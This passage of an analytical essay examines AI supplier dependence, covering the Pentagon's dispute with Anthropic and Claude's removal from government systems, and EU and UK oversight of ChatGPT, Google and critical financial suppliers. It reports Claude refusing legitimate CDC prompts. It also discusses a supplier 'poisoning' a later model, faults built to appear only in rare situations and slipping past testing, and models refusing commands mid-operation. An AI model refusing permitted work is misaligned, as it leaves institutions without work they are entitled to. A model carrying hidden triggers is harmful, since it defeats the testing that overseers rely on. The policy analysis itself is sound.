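This finding fits poorly with Katsas's statement that Anthropic can enforce its contract through training. The government's briefs in California repeatedly cited one real example of refusals, from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. The incident shows that trained limits can obstruct legitimate public work, and that users notice. It does not show that Anthropic had trained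 the military version to enforce the two disputed limits, though the company could try to do so in a future model.

The government's account of the danger changed during the case. Michael first said that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. After undisputed evidence showed that an installed model does not change and that Anthropic cannot access it, the government's lawyers instead cited the risk that the company would "poison" the next version.

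Cloud companies and the department test each new model before approving it, but the tests can miss faults. If a model passes *n* tests drawn at random from its future work without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 3,000 clean tests, it might still fail once in every 1,000 requests, or 20 times a day in a system that handles 20,000 requests daily. Random tests are even less likely to find a fault that someone has designed to appear only in one rare situation.

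Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded in California that this is true of every large language model, so it is a reason to test all of them, and the case for singling out Anthropic has to rest on the company's conduct.

A hospital with an ordinary online subscription has much less control than the department. The supplier runs the model on its own or rented computers, so it can replace the model, monitor requests or close the account. The hospital might notice a change only when its results get worse.

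Governments can also control suppliers by means other than procurement. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to restrict two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. Within the previous four months, the government had acted against Anthropic for refusing to remove restrictions, but this time the administration was concerned that the models' safety restrictions might fail. It lifted the controls a few weeks later, after agreeing on safeguards with the company.

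### How long removal took

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys services for other federal agencies, runs a multi-model gateway called USAi. The GSA removed Claude far faster than the military did.

| Place | Order | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| USAi | 27 February | GSA announced the immediate suspension of all Anthropic models |
| Treasury Department | Announced 2 March | Models unavailable by the end of the week |
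| Military systems and contracts | 5 March | Deadline of 180 days, or 1 September; removal still under way on 25 September |

By 25 September the military's removal had lasted at least 204 days. The court case may have slowed it, because Lin suspended one of the two designations in March, though the other stayed in force.

These times measure different things. GSA stopped offering Claude, while the military also had to make sure that systems with Claude built in kept working. The other suppliers' models were already on USAi, so an employee who wanted a memo summarised could use one of them. Lin's order doesn't name the replacement models or report how long agencies took to get the same work done as before.

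The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Ideally, staff would have done this before the model was turned off.

Replacing Claude in the military's systems starts with finding it, because it may be inside a contractor's product or in a tool that the contractor bought from another company. Engineers then have to adapt the product to a new model, and cloud companies and the department have to test that model before approving it for operations. Trade associations told Lin that their members would have to re-engineer what they sell to the government. Replacement is possible, since one Anthropic partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, but the order does not give the time or cost.

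Contractors also had to work out what the ban covered. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's briefing, reports that government lawyers said the § 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude in other work, or even from using it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The rule under the other law forbids using Claude "as part of the performance of the contract". National Law Review asks whether this includes a personnel or accounting tool that supports the work indirectly, and expects some contractors to remove Claude entirely to be safe.

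The D.C. Circuit accepted the department's preference for a "clean break" partly because checking each use would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. An institution that doesn't know where it uses a model may therefore end up with a wider ban than it needs. A current list of every system that relies on each model would make a narrower response possible.

### The work a gateway leaves

Suppose the hypothetical hospital's gateway can switch its purchasing office to another supplier's model in an afternoon. The office has 60 saved prompts for tasks such as checking invoices and comparing contracts. If staff test each prompt on 50 past cases and spend three minutes on each result, the testing takes 150 hours, or four weeks for one full-time employee, not counting the time needed to fix prompts that fail.

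Some failures are small but disruptive. For example, the old model might have written dates with the day first, while the new one puts the month first. A delivery due on 4 March then appears in the hospital's calendar as 3 April, and the gateway reports no error because it delivered the answer correctly.

Staff also learn a model's weaknesses. Buyers may know that the old model often missed the second page of scanned invoices, and check that page themselves. The new model may read scans well but confuse two wholesalers with similar names, which nobody thinks to check. The hospital could reduce these problems by using the second model for a tenth of its work all year, but it would have to maintain two sets of prompts.

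A gateway on the open internet can't help a system on a classified network either, because that network can use only models already installed and approved there.

USAi also shows how a gateway can become a control point, because it let GSA issue a single notice to withdraw a supplier's models from every agency using the gateway. An office that used Claude to draft public leaflets lost access over a disagreement about weapons and surveillance. The office might have kept access longer with a separate contract, although the president's order covered such contracts too.

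### Can a supplier's limits protect the public?

Anthropic's limits could protect people from errors, such as an autonomous weapon attacking the wrong building, and from deliberate misuse by an institution. A developer has seen its model fail in tests, so it may know better than the customer what the model can't do reliably. A promise to use Claude only lawfully already rules out illegal surveillance, so Anthropic's surveillance limit matters most when surveillance is legal but harmful, or when the government's lawyers interpret the law too loosely.

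The protection is weak in both cases if the customer can switch suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the agreement's reported safeguards as "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival.

Suppose three suppliers could do the work, and each has an 80% chance of keeping the same limit under pressure. The department needs only one to drop it, and if they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Even if all three keep the limit, one that exists only in a contract depends on the customer's honesty, because the suppliers can't see the prompts.

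The refusal drew public attention to the department's policy, and the lawsuits revealed months of private emails. The refusal may also have delayed some uses while the department looked for a replacement. But a supplier can drop a limit as freely as it adopted it, and Anthropic had already agreed to drop most of its other limits.

### Does a private company hold a veto?

Katsas described a "deeply sobering prospect" of restricted models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). If commanders rely on a model that refuses an order in combat, its supplier has in effect overruled them, whatever the contract allows. Even if the supplier's managers have good judgement, they are not accountable to voters.

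Anthropic could refuse to license Claude for two purposes, but it could not stop the department from pursuing them with another model or without one. It also could not monitor operations or switch Claude off. Requesting exceptions by phone, as was suggested, would have given the company a say in individual operations, but the department never accepted that arrangement.

A supplier's refusal to sell is closer to a veto when the customer has no substitute ready. If the department needed a capability within a week and replacing Claude took six months, Anthropic's refusal would leave the department without that capability for months after it was needed. The department could reduce Anthropic's power by keeping a second model approved on its classified networks.

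If only a few companies can do the work, they set the same limits, and customers take a long time to switch, a supplier's limits protect the public better but also become a more serious veto over government. Private limits strong enough to stop a government from misusing AI could therefore also stop it from doing something legitimate.

Congress could avoid some of this conflict by writing the limits into law. A ban on AI-assisted mass surveillance would apply whichever model the department used, and a court could enforce it without relying on a supplier to notice a breach. But legislators can be slow, and secrecy can hide violations from courts as well as companies.

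A hospital can ask the supplier for a model's limits in writing before building anything on it. It can also ask to keep using a tested version for six months after a new one arrives, and for notice of any new refusals that affect its work. The pharmacy should test whether the new version will discuss doses of dangerous drugs before using it in patient care.

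## Public supervision: ChatGPT under EU law and critical suppliers in finance

The Department of War could bargain with Anthropic directly, but a patient or a bank customer usually has no contract with the company that supplies an institution's assistant. Public law can protect these people by placing duties on suppliers. Two EU laws on online services now apply to parts of the assistant layer, and the EU and the UK also supervise technology suppliers that many financial firms share.

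| Rules | What triggers them | Main duties | What they can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Digital Services Act | A platform or search engine has 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess and reduce risks to the public | Assistants with fewer users, including most institutions' own |
| EU Digital Markets Act | A company controls a major gateway between businesses and consumers | Open data and features to rivals | Rivals that all rely on the same few models |
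| EU and UK rules on critical suppliers | Many financial firms depend on one supplier | Keep services running and manage incidents | Wrong answers from a service that is running normally |

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out what online services must do about illegal content and other harms. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", which placed it under the law's strictest duties. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI had declared an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to 31 March, about three and a half times the threshold for designation. *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) puts the figure disclosed in October 2025 at 120.4 million.

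ChatGPT's legal category was in doubt, though its number of users was not, because search engines traditionally return links and ChatGPT writes answers. Verfassungsblog's essay argued in February that the law should look at what a service does for its users, and the Commission reached the same result. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts and can search the web to do so, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* (2026).

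OpenAI has four months from notification, until January 2027, to meet the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Some press reports give earlier dates. The company must assess and reduce the risk that ChatGPT spreads illegal content or harms children, users' health, fundamental rights, elections or public security. Independent auditors will check this work every year, and the Commission can fine OpenAI up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* (2026).

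*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that researchers who pass a vetting process will also be able to request data from OpenAI to study risks to the public. Other researchers can collect whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. OpenAI will also have to publish a record of the advertisements it shows, which matters because it announced advertising in ChatGPT across Europe only weeks before the designation.

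### The rest of the assistant

ChatGPT often answers without searching the web. If a student asks how to appeal against an exam mark, ChatGPT might search for the university's rules or answer from its training, and the student sees the same window either way. The 159.1 million users are those who used search, so it is unclear how far the new duties apply to answers written without it.

Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They contrast this with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messaging. OpenAI must also assess risks from systems related to the designated service, and they see a good case that these include the chat function. Even if that argument fails, they think the assessment must cover how ChatGPT chooses, ranks and cites its sources, which would involve examining the model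 itself.

The Commission has said it can investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems "where applicable", which leaves open how much of ChatGPT the law covers. A broad reading makes more sense for users, who may not know whether an answer came from a search. OpenAI could argue that the law sets duties for search engines, and that a conversation about a poem or a spreadsheet is not a search.

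Institutions face a further gap in supervision because the Commission designated ChatGPT but not the models it runs on. A university with 30,000 staff and students might buy another company's assistant that runs on a GPT model. That assistant would have far too few users to meet the threshold for designation, but it could still repeat ChatGPT's mistakes. The university would benefit if OpenAI corrected the model, but not if it only added a warning to ChatGPT's website.

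### What an election risk assessment would have to find

A test before the US midterm elections gives an idea of what OpenAI's assessment should look for. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* reported in November 2026 on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers to questions about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

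Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which other companies' software uses to reach the model. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website. If Anthropic is right, visitors to a public library that built its help desk on that interface would get answers without those safeguards. A useful assessment would therefore test both the developer interface and the website, with web search on and off.

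The tests would also have to be repeated, because an answer that was correct in September can be wrong in October if a court moves a deadline or a county closes a polling place. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers, but only a new test could confirm that. The assessment should also weigh errors by their consequences. Missing the registration deadline prevents someone from voting, so an error about that date should count for more than a closing time that is off by ten minutes, which may still leave the person able to vote.

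ChatGPT had a lower error rate than Claude or Copilot, but it was the first AI chatbot the Commission designated. A hypothetical example shows why a threshold based on user numbers can still be reasonable. If 1% of ChatGPT's 159.1 million EU search users each asked one voting question and a tenth of the answers were wrong, about 159,000 people would get a wrong answer. If the same share of a rival's three million users asked one and a third of the answers were wrong, about 10,000 would. The larger service would misinform more people, but each voter who asked the smaller one would be more likely to get a wrong answer, and the DSA's strictest duties don't apply to the smaller service.

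### Google's search data

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) deals with a company's power over its rivals. It applies to "gatekeepers", large platforms that many businesses need in order to reach consumers. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission issued two binding decisions to Google, one on its search data and the other on Android, its operating system for phones (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026).

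Google Search has held more than 90% of the European market for decades. Every query and click shows Google which pages people find useful, and rivals with fewer users learn much less. The DMA already required Google to share such data, but Google's first offer removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries and excluded AI chatbots, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Hardly any rivals accepted the offer. Google must now share the kinds of data it uses to improve its own search, such as queries, clicks and the positions of results, but not its search algorithm. It must first remove information that could identify users.

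A chatbot can qualify if it offers web search and meets these main conditions:

- It has offered search in the EU for the last two years, or its company is less than two years old and has raised more than €50 million.
- It had an average of at least 50,000 monthly search users in the EU over the past year.
- No EU sanctions apply to it, and no country that poses a serious cybersecurity or data protection risk controls it.
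- An independent auditor confirms that it can protect the data, and checks again within six months and then every year.

ChatGPT would probably qualify, since OpenAI has reported on it as a search engine under the DSA since 2024. Oddly, the first condition would exclude some smaller companies even if they had more users than a well-funded newcomer. A ten-year-old firm that added search last year, for example, meets neither half of the condition and would have to wait another year.

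A company that qualifies can use the data only to improve its search. It could learn that people who type "infusion tubing shortage" usually click on a regulator's notice, and rank that notice higher. It may not use the data to train a general-purpose model or to copy Google's results systematically. The data will be at least seven days old. Each company can receive it for at most five years, so the Commission expects companies to develop their own search technology in that time.

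Google must remove usernames, internet addresses and exact times, so that nobody can easily link one person's queries. It must also leave out queries with rare terms, such as full names or bank account numbers. Each user must belong to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. If only 300 people in a small town search in Finnish on tablets, Google has to report a larger area or leave out their queries.

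On 28 September Google appealed against both decisions to the EU's General Court, arguing that the anonymisation is too weak and that people's private searches could leak. The search company DuckDuckGo, which would benefit from the data, replied that the anonymisation is sound, according to Mint's *Google challenges EU search-data order* (2026). Both companies have an obvious interest, but the concern deserves testing because a query can reveal something about its author even without a name. Stronger filtering could also remove useful data. A filter for rare terms, for example, may remove searches for an uncommon disease, which a small search engine probably handles worst. Sharing is due to start in January 2027, and the Commission can change the measures if independent tests find a weakness.

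### Rival assistants on Android phones

The second decision concerns what assistants can do on a phone. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android devices, where Google's Gemini has almost exclusive access to some important functions. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* on Android lists eleven features that Google must open to rivals free of charge. Users could then wake another company's assistant with a spoken word, let it read the screen, or have it operate apps in the background. Most changes are due by 1 August 2027, but Google has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

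A nurse could then choose an assistant other than Gemini to send messages or fill in a shopping order on her phone. But the decision binds Google, not shops, so a shop might still forbid agents in its terms, as Amazon does.

Google may set security and privacy conditions for five of the features, including screen automation and access to data that apps store on the phone. These five are among the most valuable to a rival because they let an assistant understand what the user is doing and act on it. To use them, an assistant will have to obtain a certificate. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, criticises this arrangement because Google, or a body it approves, decides whether its competitors pass. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious harm.

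The Commission has a reasonable answer, since a malicious assistant that can read the screen and operate a banking app could empty an account. It forbids Google from adding commercial conditions, involves independent certifiers and requires a decision within four weeks of an application. The analysis's complaint that some conditions are hard to check is more convincing. One of them is being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is harder to test than whether a particular command works. If Google rejects a rival for being too easy to trick, the Commission may need its own security experts to judge whether Google would have passed the same test.

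### Finding the suppliers that many banks share

Financial regulators have long worried that one failure could spread through the whole system. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their IT contracts. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which coordinate the supervision of banks, insurers and markets, collect these registers and look for suppliers that appear repeatedly. According to Spain's markets regulator, the Authorities published their first list of critical suppliers on 18 November 2025 (CNMV, 2025).

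According to PwC Legal, the authorities judge whether a supplier is critical by how many customers it has, how easily firms could replace it and how much damage a disruption would do. For example, a company that provides canteen software to 500 banks would matter less than one that processes payments for 20.

In the UK, a financial regulator usually starts the process by recommending a supplier. The Treasury then gives the supplier three months to respond and takes up to three more to decide, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*. If it designates the supplier, it also specifies which services are important enough to need the more detailed rules.

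| | EU | UK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who designates | European Supervisory Authorities | The Treasury |
| Companies designated | 19, as of July 2026 | 9, as of 17 November 2026 |
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud companies | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI or Anthropic | No | No |

The UK's first four designations, which took effect on 13 July 2026, were all cloud companies. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The EU's list is broader and includes data centres, telephone companies and consultancies. It still had 19 names in July (National Law Review, *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*).

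No company on either list is mainly a developer of AI models, although Google and Microsoft sell access to models through their clouds. The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee welcomed the July designations but said the government may also need to designate specific AI firms as financial companies use more AI, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. A six-month process could be slow for AI firms. If 50 banks adopted the same new model in January, the Treasury might not designate its developer until summer, even if a regulator noticed the trend at once.

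### What financial authorities know about AI

Several international bodies have studied these dependencies. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. The report found that authorities were at an early stage in monitoring how firms use AI, and that data gaps and inconsistent definitions made comparison difficult. It encouraged authorities to monitor AI more closely and align their definitions and measures.

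The scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, went further in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (December 2025). It warned that having few suppliers and firms using similar models could worsen existing dangers, such as many institutions holding the same investments. It favoured combining competition and consumer protection policies with changes to how financial firms are regulated and supervised. These proposals are based more on how AI could plausibly cause losses than on measured losses.

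By mid-2026 the authorities were more worried about attackers who use AI. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) warns that AI tools can quickly find weaknesses in shared infrastructure and exploit single points of failure, citing a May 2026 International Monetary Fund post, *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks*. It also cites a June ESRB warning that disruption lasting several days, or hitting several institutions at once, could harm the wider economy. The proposed remedies include inventories of all software and AI components, faster repairs, and tests in which several systems fail together.

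AI-assisted attacks and a bank's own dependence on AI are different problems, even if the same inventory helps with both. A bank that uses no AI can suffer an AI-assisted attack through its cloud provider, and a well-defended bank can lose a day's work when its AI model stops working.

Financial firms in the EU reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, the first year of compulsory reporting. That was 0.18 per firm, and about a third of the incidents affected more than one country, according to ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents*. Nearly a third of the incidents began with a failure at an outside company, according to A&O Shearman's *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents*. The direct effect on customers was generally limited. These totals do not show how many incidents involved AI models or how many came from the same supplier. If 60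 banks reported the same cloud failure, it would look much like 60 separate problems until someone compared the causes.

### Who may inspect one bank's assistant

Suppose a bank in Frankfurt uses an assistant to summarise loan applications. The bank buys the underlying model through a designated cloud company, which hosts it, but the AI company that developed it is not designated.

| Who looks | What they may examine | What they may not reach |
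| --- | --- | --- |
| The bank's supervisor | The bank's controls, contracts and fallback plans | The developer's own tests, unless the bank can obtain them |
| European Supervisory Authorities | The cloud company's services to financial firms | The developer directly |
| The bank | Whatever its contracts allow, including audits and information on subcontractors | Training data and methods, unless it has negotiated access |
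| The Commission under the DSA | ChatGPT, if OpenAI is the developer | The bank's private assistant |
| Auditors under the DMA | How a search service or chatbot protects Google's data | The loan summaries |

The bank's contracts are the main way to reach the developer. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that the supervisors' July statement places no new legal duties on AI suppliers. Instead, DORA requires banks to obtain contractual rights from their technology suppliers, such as the right to audit them, be told about incidents, control subcontracting and take their data when they leave. The requirements are stricter if the service supports a "critical or important function", and can include letting testers imitate a real attack. The bank therefore has to decide whether summarising loans is such a function. It might decide that it is not because a loan officer makes the final decision,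 even if the officer rarely reads more than the summary.

If a fire at a data centre stops the model, these arrangements should work fairly well. The cloud company has to manage the risk, and the supervisors can check whether it prepared. The bank should have its own fallback, ideally on a different cloud from the main service so that one failure doesn't stop both.

A wrong answer is harder to catch than an outage. Suppose the developer updates the model and it starts to leave out the last line of scanned tables, so some loan summaries omit a debt. The cloud company's computers are all working, so there is no outage to report. If 40 banks use the model, each may see a few bad loans and blame its own staff. Each bank's supervisor could investigate the mistake, but might have no reason to link it to mistakes at the other 39 banks.

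Supervisors could look for such errors by giving every bank the same 200 invented loan files once a quarter and comparing the summaries the banks' assistants produce. If many assistants missed the same debts, supervisors would know to look for a shared cause, whether or not the banks had named the model in their registers. Banks would need time to run the test, and supervisors would have to write new files each quarter so that nobody could prepare.

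A British bank would be in a similar position. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), the Bank of England and two other regulators jointly oversee the designated suppliers, but only for the resilience of their services to financial firms. The regulators can gather information, assess the suppliers, and make and enforce rules for them. Banks remain responsible for choosing and checking their suppliers.

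### Do the duties favour large companies?

Audits for banks could favour large suppliers, as certification of agents could. Suppose each bank's audit costs a model supplier €20,000 in staff time and 30 banks ask for one. The total of €600,000 would hardly matter to a company with billions in revenue, but a supplier with annual sales of €3 million would spend a fifth of its revenue on audits. Some banks might avoid the small supplier for this reason.

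The rules partly address this objection. The DSA's strictest duties start only at 45 million users, and the UK government expects to designate few suppliers, so most small companies never face direct supervision under either. The DMA decision also exempts small and medium-sized companies from an extra charge that Google may add in exceptional cases. But these exemptions don't cover the audits that banks request under DORA, because a bank needs audit rights from small suppliers too. The European Supervisory Authorities say that a firm's measures should be proportionate to its size and risks. Banks could reduce the cost further by accepting one shared audit, which in the example would save the supplier €580,000 if the audit cost no more than a single bank's.

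Designation could also help the companies it burdens if banks took it as a seal of approval. The FCA states that designation is not the same as authorisation, but a cautious purchasing manager may still prefer a cloud company that three regulators examine to one that no regulator examines. That preference would be partly justified, since the examination may make the company safer.

### How much supervisors can see

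A supervisor may struggle to use its legal powers against a foreign company. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the EU's list of critical suppliers includes some European subsidiaries of American cloud companies, but that regulators' control over the providers could be limited. A subsidiary in Ireland may sign the contracts while engineers in the United States decide when to update the software.

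To reduce this problem, DORA requires each critical supplier to name a legal entity as its supervisor's contact point, preferably an EU subsidiary with enough resources, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*. The suppliers also pay fees for their supervision, and several authorities examine them together. The EU and UK authorities have agreed to share information, which should reduce duplicate questions because both supervise the same four cloud groups. The European Supervisory Authorities have already asked relevant critical suppliers how they manage the risks from advanced AI models, and plan to cover these risks in their 2027 examinations.

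Outsiders can also notice problems that supervisors miss, if they have enough information. The DSA gives researchers a legal route to data, but the final Android decision guarantees outsiders less information than an earlier draft did. According to Wolters Kluwer's analysis, the draft would have made Google supply public versions of all its progress reports. Google now has to do this automatically only for its final report on each feature, so rivals may find it harder to spot a broken promise early and complain.

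If a bank's register lists only "cloud services", supervisors cannot tell which model its assistant uses, and this basic detail may be the most useful information they lack. They could ask every firm to name the model, its version and the tasks it supports, and to update the entry whenever one changes. Supervisors could then count how many banks would have to stop summarising loans if one developer withdrew its model. A list of suppliers would still be an awkward place to record a shared protocol such as MCP, which a foundation hosts and nobody sells.
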